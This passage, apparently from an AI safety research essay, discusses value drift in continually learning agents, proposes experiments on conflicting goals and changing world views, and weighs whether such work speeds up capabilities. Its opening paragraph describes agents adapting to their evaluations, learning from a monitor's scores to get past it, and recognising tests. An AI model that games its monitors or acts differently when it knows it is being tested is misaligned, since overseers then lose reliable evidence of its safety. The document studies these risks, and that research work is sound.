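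A capable agent may also adapt to its evaluations, as Chan warns. Subramani and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent that sees and learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past it. Drift may be easier to detect in a small model that cannot recognise a test than in a capable one. Good results from a small model are therefore weak evidence that a capable model with the same scores is safe.

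Reflection is the hardest difference to reproduce. A capable agent might not only resolve conflicts between its goals but also change its values because its picture of the world has changed. Subramani and colleagues give the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who came to believe that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. Parfit then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare might similarly become convinced that consciousness, as people usually understand it, does not exist. It might then keep its old value, attach it to something else, or stop valuing anything. We can't learn which of these would happen by testing a model that does not follow such arguments.

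### Experiments on conflicting goals and new world views

Aether's researchers propose ways to study reflection without waiting for it to arise by itself. In one experiment, they would train a model to pursue different goals in different contexts, then put it in a situation that activates all of them. For example, a coding assistant might learn to prioritise candour when reviewing code and punctuality when scheduling work. The researchers would then ask it to schedule a code review and would record how it reasoned about the conflict between the two.

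In a second version, the agent also learns from its choices. It chooses between two principles, such as reducing suffering and following instructions, and sees what happens. It then explains what it should do differently, writes imagined examples of the new behaviour, and trains on them. After several rounds, the candour experiment's tests could show whether the agent applies its conclusions to unfamiliar choices. A control agent should reflect on practical questions instead, to separate the effects of reflecting on values from those of self-training.

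Aether's researchers suggest studying changes in world view with "vintage" models, trained only on text from before a certain date. An experimenter could explain a later philosophical breakthrough to such a model and see whether it draws the implications for its values. In a simpler version, the experimenter teaches an ordinary model an invented fact, such as that explorers have found a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, then checks whether the model cares about that animal's welfare as it does about other animals'. The researchers would repeat this with many facts to avoid relying on one odd example.

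Teaching one copy of a model an idea through its prompt and another copy the same idea through training would also provide evidence on the dispute over notes and weights. If both copies changed their choices in the same way, notes would be a reasonable substitute in that case. A model trained without linear algebra could test Byrnes's prediction too, although removing every trace of the subject would be difficult.

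These experiments would partly close the gap in reflection, because they make the model think about its goals. They would not show how often a deployed agent would do this unprompted, and goals installed for an experiment may be easier to dislodge than those from thorough character training. Running the experiments on models of several sizes, with different amounts of character training, would address two more gaps. Running the second version for months would help close the gap in length of deployment. None of these experiments would solve test awareness, because a capable model might expect an evaluator to ask about conflicting values.

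### Could this research speed up the risk?

A realistic testbed needs an agent that learns well from experience, which is what many companies are trying to build. A method that stops a laboratory agent from forgetting could also make commercial agents more useful, and so bring forward the deployments that the research is meant to prepare for. A benchmark can have the same effect if developers use it to improve their systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a precedent, since it made language models easier to control but probably also sped up the development of more powerful ones.

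The strongest reply is that companies will work on continual learning anyway, and early safety research could influence which kind they adopt. If readable notes become standard first, developers will build tools around them, and switching to opaque updates will be worthwhile only if the benefit is larger. This is a reason to improve notes, but it does not justify every project that makes agents learn better.

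The risk of accelerating capabilities also differs between experiments. The candour experiment uses existing algorithms on a small open model, so it would give developers little new capability. Inventing a better way to consolidate months of experience would give them much more, and researchers who do that need a specific reason to expect the safety benefit to outweigh the acceleration. Many questions about drift can be studied without a better learner, so it makes sense to start with existing methods.
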